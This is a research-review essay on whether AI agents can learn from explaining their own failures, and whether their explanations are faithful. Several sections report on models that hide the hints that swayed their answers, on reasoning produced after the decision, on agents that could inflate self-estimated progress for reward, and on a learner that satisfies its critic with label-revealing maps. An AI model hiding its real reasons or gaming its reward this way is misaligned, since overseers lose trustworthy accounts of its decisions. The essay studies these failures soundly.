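DecoyMNIST tests whether a network relies on a shortcut. Each image has a small grey square in one corner. In training, the square's shade matches the digit, so a network can do well by ignoring the digit. At test time the shade is random. Self-explanation raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.0%, even though the learner and the critic had both seen only images where the shade matched the digit. The gain is hard to explain, because the shade could have helped the critic too. Stammer and colleagues think the critic's feedback pushes the learner towards more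 distinctive features, but they leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

### Did the explanations match the decisions?

Stammer and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing parts of the input. If a map is faithful, deleting the pixels it marks as important should reduce accuracy more than deleting random ones. On MNIST, the ordinary network's maps failed this test, scoring −1.3 points, but the score rose to 16.5 after self-explanation training. A second measure, where lower is better, tests whether the marked pixels are enough for the decision. It improved from 23.1 to −0.2. On the birds, the first score barely changed, from 64.5 to 64.6, while the second improved from 10.4 to 6.3.

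Another of their results suggests that the learner may have satisfied the critic in an unintended way. They trained a simple linear classifier to name the class of an X-ray from the learner's map alone. It was right 99.9% of the time on maps it hadn't seen, while the learner, with the X-ray itself, was right only 63.4% of the time. The classifier's accuracy probably comes from the formula for the map rather than from what the learner found in the X-rays, because the formula starts from the output for the correct class and so uses the label. A learner could then do well with the critic by giving each class a recognisable style of map, whether or not the map picks out anything useful.

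This weakens the claim that the explanations became more relevant to the task, but it doesn't cancel the gains in accuracy, which Stammer and colleagues measured on ordinary test images. Another reservation is that the two networks had the same number of training steps but very different amounts of computation. In the version with maps, a batch of images took about 0.71 seconds to go through the explain, reflect and revise steps, compared with 0.003 seconds in usual training.

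### Why ColorMNIST defeated the method

In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours are random at test time. If all the nines in training were purple, a network that relied on colour would classify a purple zero as a nine.

Stammer and colleagues gave the critic a separate set of images in which colour no longer matched the digit. The self-explaining network then scored 46.0%, below the 57.6% it scored when the critic saw only misleading images. An ordinary network trained directly on both sets scored 87.2%.

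The form of the explanation causes this failure. A map of important pixels can show whether a network uses the corner square or the digit, because the two are in different places. But colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a network that recognises a nine by its purple colour and one that recognises it by its loop and tail can both produce a map that highlights the nine. The critic can't tell the two networks apart, so its feedback can't teach the learner to use shape instead of colour.

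The extra images contained the missing evidence, and the ordinary network used it. The self-explaining learner never trained on those images directly. It could get their evidence only through the critic's response to the maps, and the maps had already lost the distinction. Stammer and colleagues expect that explanations in terms of concepts, with colour and shape listed separately, would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. A coding agent's explanation can have the same weakness. If the agent reports only that line 12 caused the failure, we still can't tell whether the loop starts too late or ends too early.

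These experiments relied on a good deal of human input. The two versions that classified images needed class labels. The bird classifier also used concepts that people had defined, and the images that broke the misleading patterns came from the test sets. A third version, which answered questions about photographs, trained on questions with correct answers. Its critic approved an explanation if it was worded closely enough to one that a person had written. In a single run, this version reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

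### Explaining why another action was better

Zha, Guan and Kambhampati (2021) used explanations to help a reinforcement learning agent learn from ambiguous demonstrations. For example, if a robot sees someone pick up a red cup that is also the nearest cup, it can't tell from that demonstration whether colour or distance matters. Their agent looked for relations between objects that could explain why a demonstration had succeeded, then used them to guide its learning. They reported more stable training and better performance, but the agent still needed demonstrations and a reward.

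STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) applied a related idea to language models. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and it trains on the reasoning if the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model receives the correct one as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. It then trains on that reasoning with the hint removed. People have to supply the correct answers. The reasoning written from a hint is a justification, because the model builds it backwards from an answer it didn't reach.

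Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, give the agent the results of its own actions before it explains anything. They begin with expert demonstrations of tasks such as shopping online or planning a trip. At each point in a demonstration, the model proposes a few actions of its own, and the system carries them out and records the results. The model then explains why the expert's action was better, based on what happened after each action. Finally, it trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action, given only the original situation.

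In one example, a shopper wants a shirt for under $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt at $15, while the model would have clicked on a red one at $30. The model explains that the red shirt matches the colour preference but is over budget. A model that only imitated the click might learn to choose blue shirts.

In tests of three language models in eight environments, self-reflection beat plain imitation of the expert in all 24 combinations, by 0.6 to 15 points. It helped most in travel planning, where a plan has to satisfy many constraints at once. Success there rose from 17–19% to about 32% for all three models.

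They also trained a version without explanations, which learned to predict the results of its own actions before it imitated the expert. It matched or beat self-reflection in 11 of the 24 combinations. These are the success rates for one of the models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitating, with reasons written in the style of STaR | 25.0% | 74.2% |
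| Predicting the results of its own actions, then imitating | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Explaining why the expert's action was better | 58.2% | 85.2% |

STaR-style explanations also defended the expert's actions, but the model wrote them without trying any alternatives. Training on them lowered success on WebShop by 22 points, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues think the model learned from invented facts. This drop and the success of the version without explanations suggest that much of the benefit came from seeing what the alternatives led to. Explanations added most when the task required the model to weigh several constraints.

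The method needs no reward, but it relies on the expert being right. The model has to explain why the expert's action was better even when its own would have worked equally well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that two to four alternatives worked best. With many more, some also led to success, which made the contrast with the expert's action less clear. The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed. On WebShop, an agent that learned from its own experience did better with one-eighth of the demonstrations than plain imitation did with all of them.

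### Turning hindsight into a reward

Many tasks have an automatic check for success, which is a cheaper source of feedback than an expert. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to learn from such checks. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the only score is success or failure and every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that task.

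Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use reflection to distinguish between failures. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, judges whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson. The estimate, $\phi$, becomes an extra reward:

$$R_{\text{int}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi)$$

$\Phi$ is the best average success rate that any earlier group of attempts reached on that task. If $\Phi$ is 25%, an attempt that found the right product but failed to buy it might get an estimate of 0.6 and so earn 0.35. Once $\Phi$ reaches 60%, the same partial progress earns nothing.

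The system stores the lessons and chooses one based on how similar the earlier task was to the current one and how well attempts have gone when the lesson was in use, with a bonus for lessons it has seldom tried. Only half of the training attempts have lessons in their context, so the model also practises without them.

There are two versions of the reflection step. In the prompted version, the model knows whether the attempt succeeded and can compare it with an earlier attempt that had the opposite result. In the trained version, the model sees only the record of the attempt, and it earns a reward for judging correctly whether it succeeded. These are the success rates for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, where GiGPO is a refinement of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation:

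| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| RetroAgent, prompted reflection | 91.7% | 78.9% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6% | 82.3% | 38.3% | 48.2% |

Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that a single wrong push can make unsolvable. Partial progress is especially informative there, and the gain over GRPO was 27 points.

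Unlike GRPO, RetroAgent has an extra reward, trains with lessons in its context, and uses its stored lessons during the test. The results are therefore evidence for the combination and don't isolate what the written explanations contribute. The reward for reflection depends only on whether the model correctly judges success or failure, so a reflection that recognises a failure but blames the wrong step gets the same reward as one that blames the right step. People supplied the tasks and the checks that determine success.

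In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first tested whether frozen models benefit from judging their own progress. On 256 WebShop tasks, asking for a progress estimate before each action lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the model treated an available colour as already selected. Success rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the models could see examples of progress estimates they had made after learning how an attempt ended. But examples with random estimates and made-up reasons gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so accurate hindsight added only about five successes out of 256 tasks for each model.

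Their training method, RePro, makes more use of hindsight. The agent estimates its progress as it acts, then goes back over the finished attempt, knowing the result, and gives each step a new estimate from 0 to 1. Each step earns a reward in proportion to the rise in these later estimates, and the agent earns more if its estimates at the time agree with them. With $p_t$ for the later estimate at step $t$ and $\beta$ set to 0.1, the progress rewards over $T$ steps add up to:

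$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \beta\,(p_{t+1} - p_t) = \beta\,(p_T - p_1)$$

The intermediate estimates cancel out, so if the estimates in a successful attempt go from 0 to 1, the total is 0.1 whatever the agent estimates in between. The estimates mainly affect when the reward arrives, and so which actions get the credit.

The cancellation may matter a good deal. Ma and colleagues also tried using the agent's progress estimate directly as the reward for each step, which meant an agent could increase its reward just by claiming more progress. The results ranged from 12.9 points worse to 6.0 points better than those of an agent that made progress estimates but wasn't rewarded for them. RePro was better in all six combinations of model and environment, by between 5.8 and 17.5 points.

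Some of that gain came from training before reinforcement learning, when the agent learned from successful attempts with progress estimates written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4. Agents that had this training but no retrospective rewards reached between 75.0% and 79.7% on WebShop at their best, while RePro reached between 81.6% and 84.4%, so the retrospective rewards added about five to seven points. On ALFWorld, an agent that faced only a penalty for badly formatted estimates averaged 97.8% with the largest model, slightly above RePro's 97.5%.

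RePro's agents write reasons for their estimates, but the reward uses only the numbers. Much of the method is closer to Kearney and colleagues' introspective explanation than to a causal account of failure. The estimates can also be badly wrong. One agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for a dress shirt, estimated its progress at 100%, and bought the shirt. Besides the annotated attempts, RePro needs tasks with a reward, and its instructions describe to the agent what a sensible series of estimates looks like.

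### Training on the explanation and nothing else

All of these methods also train the model's actions, through imitation or a reward. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, removed that part. Their agent attempts a programming task, sees the available feedback, and writes a short explanation. The explanation identifies an important assumption or decision, gives the evidence for or against it, corrects it if necessary, and describes when the lesson applies. The model then trains to reproduce the explanation:

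$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(h,\,y)} \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h,\, y_{<j})$$

Here $h$ is a shortened record of the attempt with its feedback, $y$ is the explanation, and $N$ is the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the explanations. Training makes each token of the explanation more probable, given the record and the tokens before it, but doesn't directly make the recorded actions more probable. The agent attempts its next task without a stored lesson in its context or an extra reflection step.

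In one attempt, the agent had to fix a Python library in which an internal parameter called "session" clashed with a data field of the same name. It renamed the parameter in one function but missed the same clash in a second function, and a test failed. In its explanation, the agent identified the oversight and recommended checking related functions whenever an internal name might clash with a user's. Training the model to write this explanation is meant to make it more likely to check the second function next time, because the same weights produce its explanations and its actions.

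Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 767 tasks. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They compared the result with several other kinds of training:

| What the model trained on | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.2% |
| Successful retries, and the reflections that led to them | 45.6% |
| Critiques of its attempts by another model | 46.0% |
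| Its own critiques and revisions, if the revision passed | 46.8% |
| Its own attempts, including failures, without explanations | 47.0% |
| Its own attempts, weighted by reward (GRPO) | 48.0% |
| Its own explanations only | 49.2% |

The lead over GRPO is six problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, the body of the paper reports 29.0% for explanation training and 25.3% for GRPO, though the abstract gives 26.8% for explanation training. Explanation training was clearly faster, reaching 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. A larger model, with 9 billion weights, solved 58.8% after explanation training and 55.8% after GRPO.

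The most useful test of whether explaining helps is a comparison with the model that trained on its own attempts, without explanations and with the failures left in. That model gained 2.8 points, while explanation training gained 5, a difference of 11 problems. Some of this difference may come from fresh data, since the model trained on explanations kept making new attempts while the other learned from a fixed set. When Light and colleagues trained on a fixed set of explanations, the score was 48.0%, only five problems ahead of the model without explanations. So training on explanations did improve the agent, but the evidence that it beats practice without explanations is weak.

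Changing the instructions for writing explanations gave better evidence that their content matters. In one run, after each success, the model had to explain how it could have solved the task more directly. Its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens and 13.1% fewer turns than those of a model that wrote standard explanations. Nothing in the training penalised length, and the instructions for the programming tasks were the same, so the model had apparently learned to act on its own advice. However, its success rate over the same period was 58.4%, compared with 61.6% for the standard version.

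Light and colleagues also looked at which actions became more probable. GPT-6 Astra sorted each step in a set of old attempts into categories, including correct and incorrect. After explanation training, 32% of the correct steps had become more probable, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. After GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%. This is consistent with the idea that an explanation can direct credit to particular decisions, but the labels came from another model and nobody checked them independently.

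### Can a model learn from failures alone?

The main experiment doesn't show whether the model needs some successes to learn from. Light and colleagues never trained it to imitate successful actions, but many of the explanations it trained on described them, because the tasks were chosen to be ones it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They therefore also trained separate copies of the model, each on a single task that the model had failed in all of its first 64 attempts, where GRPO can't start learning.

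After 40 rounds of training, the success rate was 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. The second rose to 4.49% after 60 rounds. On a third task, the rate peaked at 1.15% and then fell to 0.73%.

These rates are low enough that the model may have been able to solve the tasks from the start. If its true success rate on the first task had been 1.75% all along, the chance of 64 failures in a row would have been:

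$$(1 - 0.0175)^{64} \approx 0.32$$

For the second task, a constant success rate of 4.49% would produce 64 straight failures about 5% of the time, so real learning is more likely there. Another thousand attempts with the untrained model would have provided stronger evidence. The clearest improvement was on a fourth task, where the success rate rose from about 3% (two of 64 attempts) to about 16% after 100 rounds, but that model had successes to learn from at the start.

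In these runs too, the model learned from more than its own explanations. It saw the output of the failed tests before it explained each failure, and that output could reveal what a correct program had to do. After the first successful attempt, later explanations could also draw on that success. Training on explanations without imitating any actions can therefore improve an agent that already succeeds some of the time. It is still uncertain whether it can help an agent that never succeeds start to succeed.

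The method doesn't check whether an explanation is right before the model trains on it, and Light and colleagues warn that this could reinforce plausible mistakes. The model's average reward on the training tasks peaked at about the 18th update and had declined by the 40th, possibly because the explanations became repetitive as the model saw the same tasks again.

### What people still supplied

All of these training loops count as fully autonomous, because the people involved did their part beforehand:

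| Work | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | Class labels or correct answers; in some versions, concepts or written explanations |
| Zha and colleagues | Demonstrations and a reward |
| Zelikman and colleagues (STaR) | Problems with correct answers |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Expert demonstrations |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Tasks with automatic checks for success |
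| Ma and colleagues | Tasks with rewards, and a larger model's annotations to start from |
| Light and colleagues | Programming tasks with tests, chosen for mixed results |

The final verdict on each attempt may be the easiest of these to do without. Light and colleagues repeated their main experiment without telling the model whether its program had passed the official tests, and it again solved 49.2% of the problems. The model still had outside feedback from error messages and the results of tests the agent had run itself, which were included in the record of each attempt. The researchers had also used the official tests to choose the 767 training tasks. Where the environment reports few errors, such as in writing a legal argument, removing the verdict would probably hurt performance much more.

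## Must the explanation be true to how the decision was made?

An explanation of a failure can be right or wrong about three separate things: why the agent acted as it did, why the result was bad, and what would work next. Faithfulness concerns only the first, so an unfaithful explanation can still lead to a good fix.

Suppose the coding agent whose function missed Friday explains that the request said "between" two dates, and that it thought this excluded the last one. It extends the loop and the test passes. An engineer then reruns the original task with the request changed to "up to and including Friday", and the agent writes the same faulty loop. The word "between" can't have been the reason, so the agent's explanation of its decision was false, even though its repair was correct. The agent could also misdiagnose the code and still repair it, just as GPT-3.5 got the right answer about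 the gift bags after blaming a correct step.

Now suppose the agent stopped the loop early because an outdated comment in the code said that date ranges leave out the last day. After the test fails, the agent blames its own misunderstanding of how the programming language handles ranges. It repairs the function and saves a note to check every range twice. In its next task, another outdated comment gives the wrong tax rate, and the agent copies it. The note doesn't help because the agent never identified the outdated comment as the cause of its first mistake.

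An agent with a reliable test can repair a single answer even if its explanation of how it reached that answer is false. To stop making that type of mistake, it needs a more accurate explanation or a lot of trial and error.

### People's accounts of their own choices

People are often wrong about their reasons as well. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, shoppers compared stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the item on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, whichever item was there. When asked why, they mentioned things like the fabric, but nobody mentioned position.

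Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, which an onlooker could also do. Such explanations will tend to be right when the real cause is obvious, but not when it is surprising.

The study's meaning is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper might be right that she liked a fabric without knowing that its position had made her like it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) pointed out that no experimental research programme had continued the work, despite the study's fame.

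### Do models mention what influenced them?

To test whether a language model's explanations are true to how it decided, researchers usually ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning.

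*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models, using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. An agent that learns from rewards could therefore pick up a habit that its explanations almost never reveal.

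Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. Hints added as text moved the model to the hinted answer in about a third of runs, or 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint:

| What the hint said | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
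|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The lowest rate, for the hint about an earlier conversation, is the most worrying for an agent that keeps notes, because it constantly reads about its own earlier choices. But that hint changed only about 11% of answers, and some of those changes may have been ordinary variation, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

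The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. For the figures above, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained words linked to the hint and passed the rest to a panel of three models. Its rate was 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with Claude's 53.9% for that hint. The gap is probably because models often mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as their reason.

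DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its rate in the earlier test. This doesn't mean the model became more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the model may have changed.

Reasoning models produce their reasoning separately from their final answer. Words linked to the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer also has less room to mention the hint. Either way, a scaffold that saves only an agent's final answers discards much of the evidence about what influenced them.

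Even a model's full written reasoning may come after the decision it is supposed to explain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on "Reasoning Theater", in which models settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for it.

An agent can partly make up for incomplete explanations by comparing many failures. If each explanation independently mentions the true cause 69.7% of the time, the chance that all five of five explanations omit it is $0.303^5$, or about 0.3%. But Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged the hint about an earlier conversation only 13.9% of the time. At that rate, the chance rises to $0.861^5$, or about 47%. Omissions are also probably not independent, since whatever kept the cause out of one explanation may keep it out of the next.

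### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Hint tests measure whether an explanation leaves out one particular cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether explanations contain useful information about how a model decides.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is:

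$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, that is six of the 20 points available, so the NSG is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including decisions about income, job changes and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about its decisions that an outsider can't work out.

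Other explanations were badly misleading. For 5% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. An agent that stored that principle as a description of how it decides would mispredict its decision in the swapped case.

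### Does a model have special access to itself?

A model might explain its decisions well just by reading a record of them and making a good guess, as an outside observer would. If it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer couldn't get from its behaviour, it could also find causes that don't appear in any log.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict features of answers they would give, such as the answer's second character, without writing the answer first. It also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

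The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict something closer to a reason. Binder and colleagues asked Llama and GPT-4o whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulating its answer internally, which may be possible for one word but not for a whole story. A coding agent's decisions are more like the story because they are spread over thousands of words.

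A model's advantage at explaining itself could also come from similarity rather than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, which could make each better at predicting itself without any introspection. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained to explain those same computations. But it also found that a model tended to explain another model better when the two were more alike.

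Experimenters can test for access more directly by changing a model's activations, which are the numbers that its network computes as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic by "injecting" concepts:

1. He recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer a request to talk about a certain word, such as "dust".
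2. He subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern specific to dust.
3. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.
4. He added the pattern to the model's activations as it answered.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported that a concept had been injected and named it in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own mention of the concept. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one.

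Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains a decision. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as its own choice. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. But an injection could make the model claim a choice it had never made.

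Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable, and the details models add about their experience may be invented. Later studies have mostly disputed what the successes mean.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models detect anything unusual rather than changes to their activations specifically. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from normal trials, but they often labelled these new trials as injections. Both models still confused the new trials with injections when they could choose "altered text" as an answer. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on Anthropic's models, so the result may not apply to Claude.

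Detecting a disturbance is also easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection but not reliably identify its content. They often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". An agent with the same limitation could tell that something had influenced it but would make up what it was.

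The results also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model with 32 billion weights read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. After reading it, the model detected injected concepts 39.9% of the time, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, out of a maximum of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits.

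A model may be able to report correctly on its workings with very little access to them. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. A simple classifier reading the activations was right 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time even when the network's weights were random. The alteration left an obvious trace, so a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its reasoning. When the researchers altered activations at a later layer, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

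Broader tests also give conflicting results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, or tendencies to act in certain ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites Song and colleagues, who found that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models.

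Models therefore probably have some access to their own states, but there is little evidence that this access extends to the causes of ordinary decisions. Noticing an injected concept in one trial out of five doesn't show that a model can tell when an outdated comment led to a faulty loop.

### Training an agent to depend on its own messages

Training may make an agent's account of itself more faithful. In the 2022 DeepMind paper *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz tried this with a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated five-room building. Each of the four outer rooms contained a duck with one of four made-up tags, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent had to find the duck with a given tag and remember where the others were for later rounds. The ducks occasionally swapped tags.

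The simplest way to get an explanation is to train a decoder, an extra part of the network that reads the agent's memory and outputs the agent's estimate of where each tag is. However, a decoder can report information that the agent has but doesn't use. Roy and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An agent is correlationally faithful if it usually goes to the location its message gives for the duck, and causally faithful if changing the message changes where it goes.

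Feeding the message back to the agent isn't enough. At each step, the agent combines its new observation $x_{t+1}$, its last message $z_t$ and its memory $m_t$ into a new memory:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)$$

The message came from the memory, so it tells the agent nothing new, and training gives the agent little reason to use it. Causal Self-Talk solves this by sometimes replacing the current memory with the memory from the start of the episode, $m_0$:

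$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_0)$$

The agent has now forgotten where the ducks are, but it still has its message. In the most successful version, it must then continue the task and earns rewards as usual, so it learns to write useful messages and to act on them.

To test the result, Roy and colleagues inserted false messages naming a random room as the duck's location. Agents with ordinary decoders almost never responded, even when the network fed the message back to them. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk went to the named room much more often. The effect was weaker with sentences than with simple codes covering all four tags.

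Roy and colleagues also had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a false message. The test therefore shows that the agent follows its message after a reset, but not that the message drives its decisions while its memory is intact. The messages also describe only the agent's beliefs about the ducks, and it learned to write them from the ducks' true locations. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" would also need the agent's goals and plans.

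The memory reset does resemble a language-model agent starting a new session with only its notes. Those notes affect the agent's next decision, and they can affect it strongly even if they are wrong about the last one.

### Finding reasons by experiment

An agent can find out why it did something without introspection, by changing its input, running itself again and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A system called CHIVE automates this for language models. It collects a model's answers to thousands of real user requests. An AI agent looks for surprising answers, then repeatedly edits the request behind each one until it finds what causes the behaviour.

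In one case, a Gemma model kept misreading the range of a simple function. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error nearly disappeared, so the names had been misleading the model. The coding agent that followed an outdated comment needed to find this kind of cause.

CHIVE used its results to train some models to predict whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, and others to write a full explanation of what caused that behaviour. In one version, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters investigated itself, so the explanations didn't come from a stronger model.

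The models learned to predict the effects of edits well. They also improved at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training data hadn't targeted hints. They were less successful at learning to write explanations. When asked why they had given an answer, only the larger model became noticeably better at mentioning a hint that had affected it, with its score rising from 0.59 to 0.68. In another test, the explanations helped weaker models predict the trained model's behaviour but made stronger models' predictions worse.

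The developers also tested for privileged access, which would let a model predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen's behaviour, and Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. The reverse test gave the same result. These results agree with Binder and colleagues' finding about challenges to an answer, and suggest that the models had learned what tends to influence Qwen rather than how to observe themselves.

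An autonomous agent could still use this method, because rerunning itself gives it evidence about its behaviour. But each rerun takes computation, and the agent has to think of the right edit to try. Knowing the cause of an error also doesn't fix it. The developers measured whether models could predict and explain their own behaviour, but not whether the models then made fewer errors.

### Does training need correct reasoning?

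If explanations help a model learn because of their content, false ones should help less. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on step-by-step reasoning in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small language models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The answer was a list of moves, and some models also learned to write out the steps of a search before answering.

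The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. It repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal. A cell six moves from the start, with the goal three cells to the right and two up, scores $6 + 5 = 11$. Every step follows exact rules, so a program can check whether the model's reasoning is valid, for example by rejecting any search that goes through a wall.

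Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the reasoning between mazes. Each training example still had the right path, but the search before it belonged to a different maze. They trained each model on 500,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new mazes of the same type:

| Type of maze | Reasoning in the training data | Correct paths | Valid reasoning among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – |
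| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Loops allowed | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Loops allowed | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Writing out a search made models much better at solving mazes, even when the searches they were trained on came from different mazes. Models trained on these mismatched searches did slightly better than models trained on the correct ones on mazes without loops, and much better on mazes with loops.

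Reinforcement learning didn't make the reasoning reliably more valid either. On mazes with loops, it raised the success rate of the model trained on correct reasoning from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid reasoning fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended on the path, so the model wasn't rewarded for valid reasoning.

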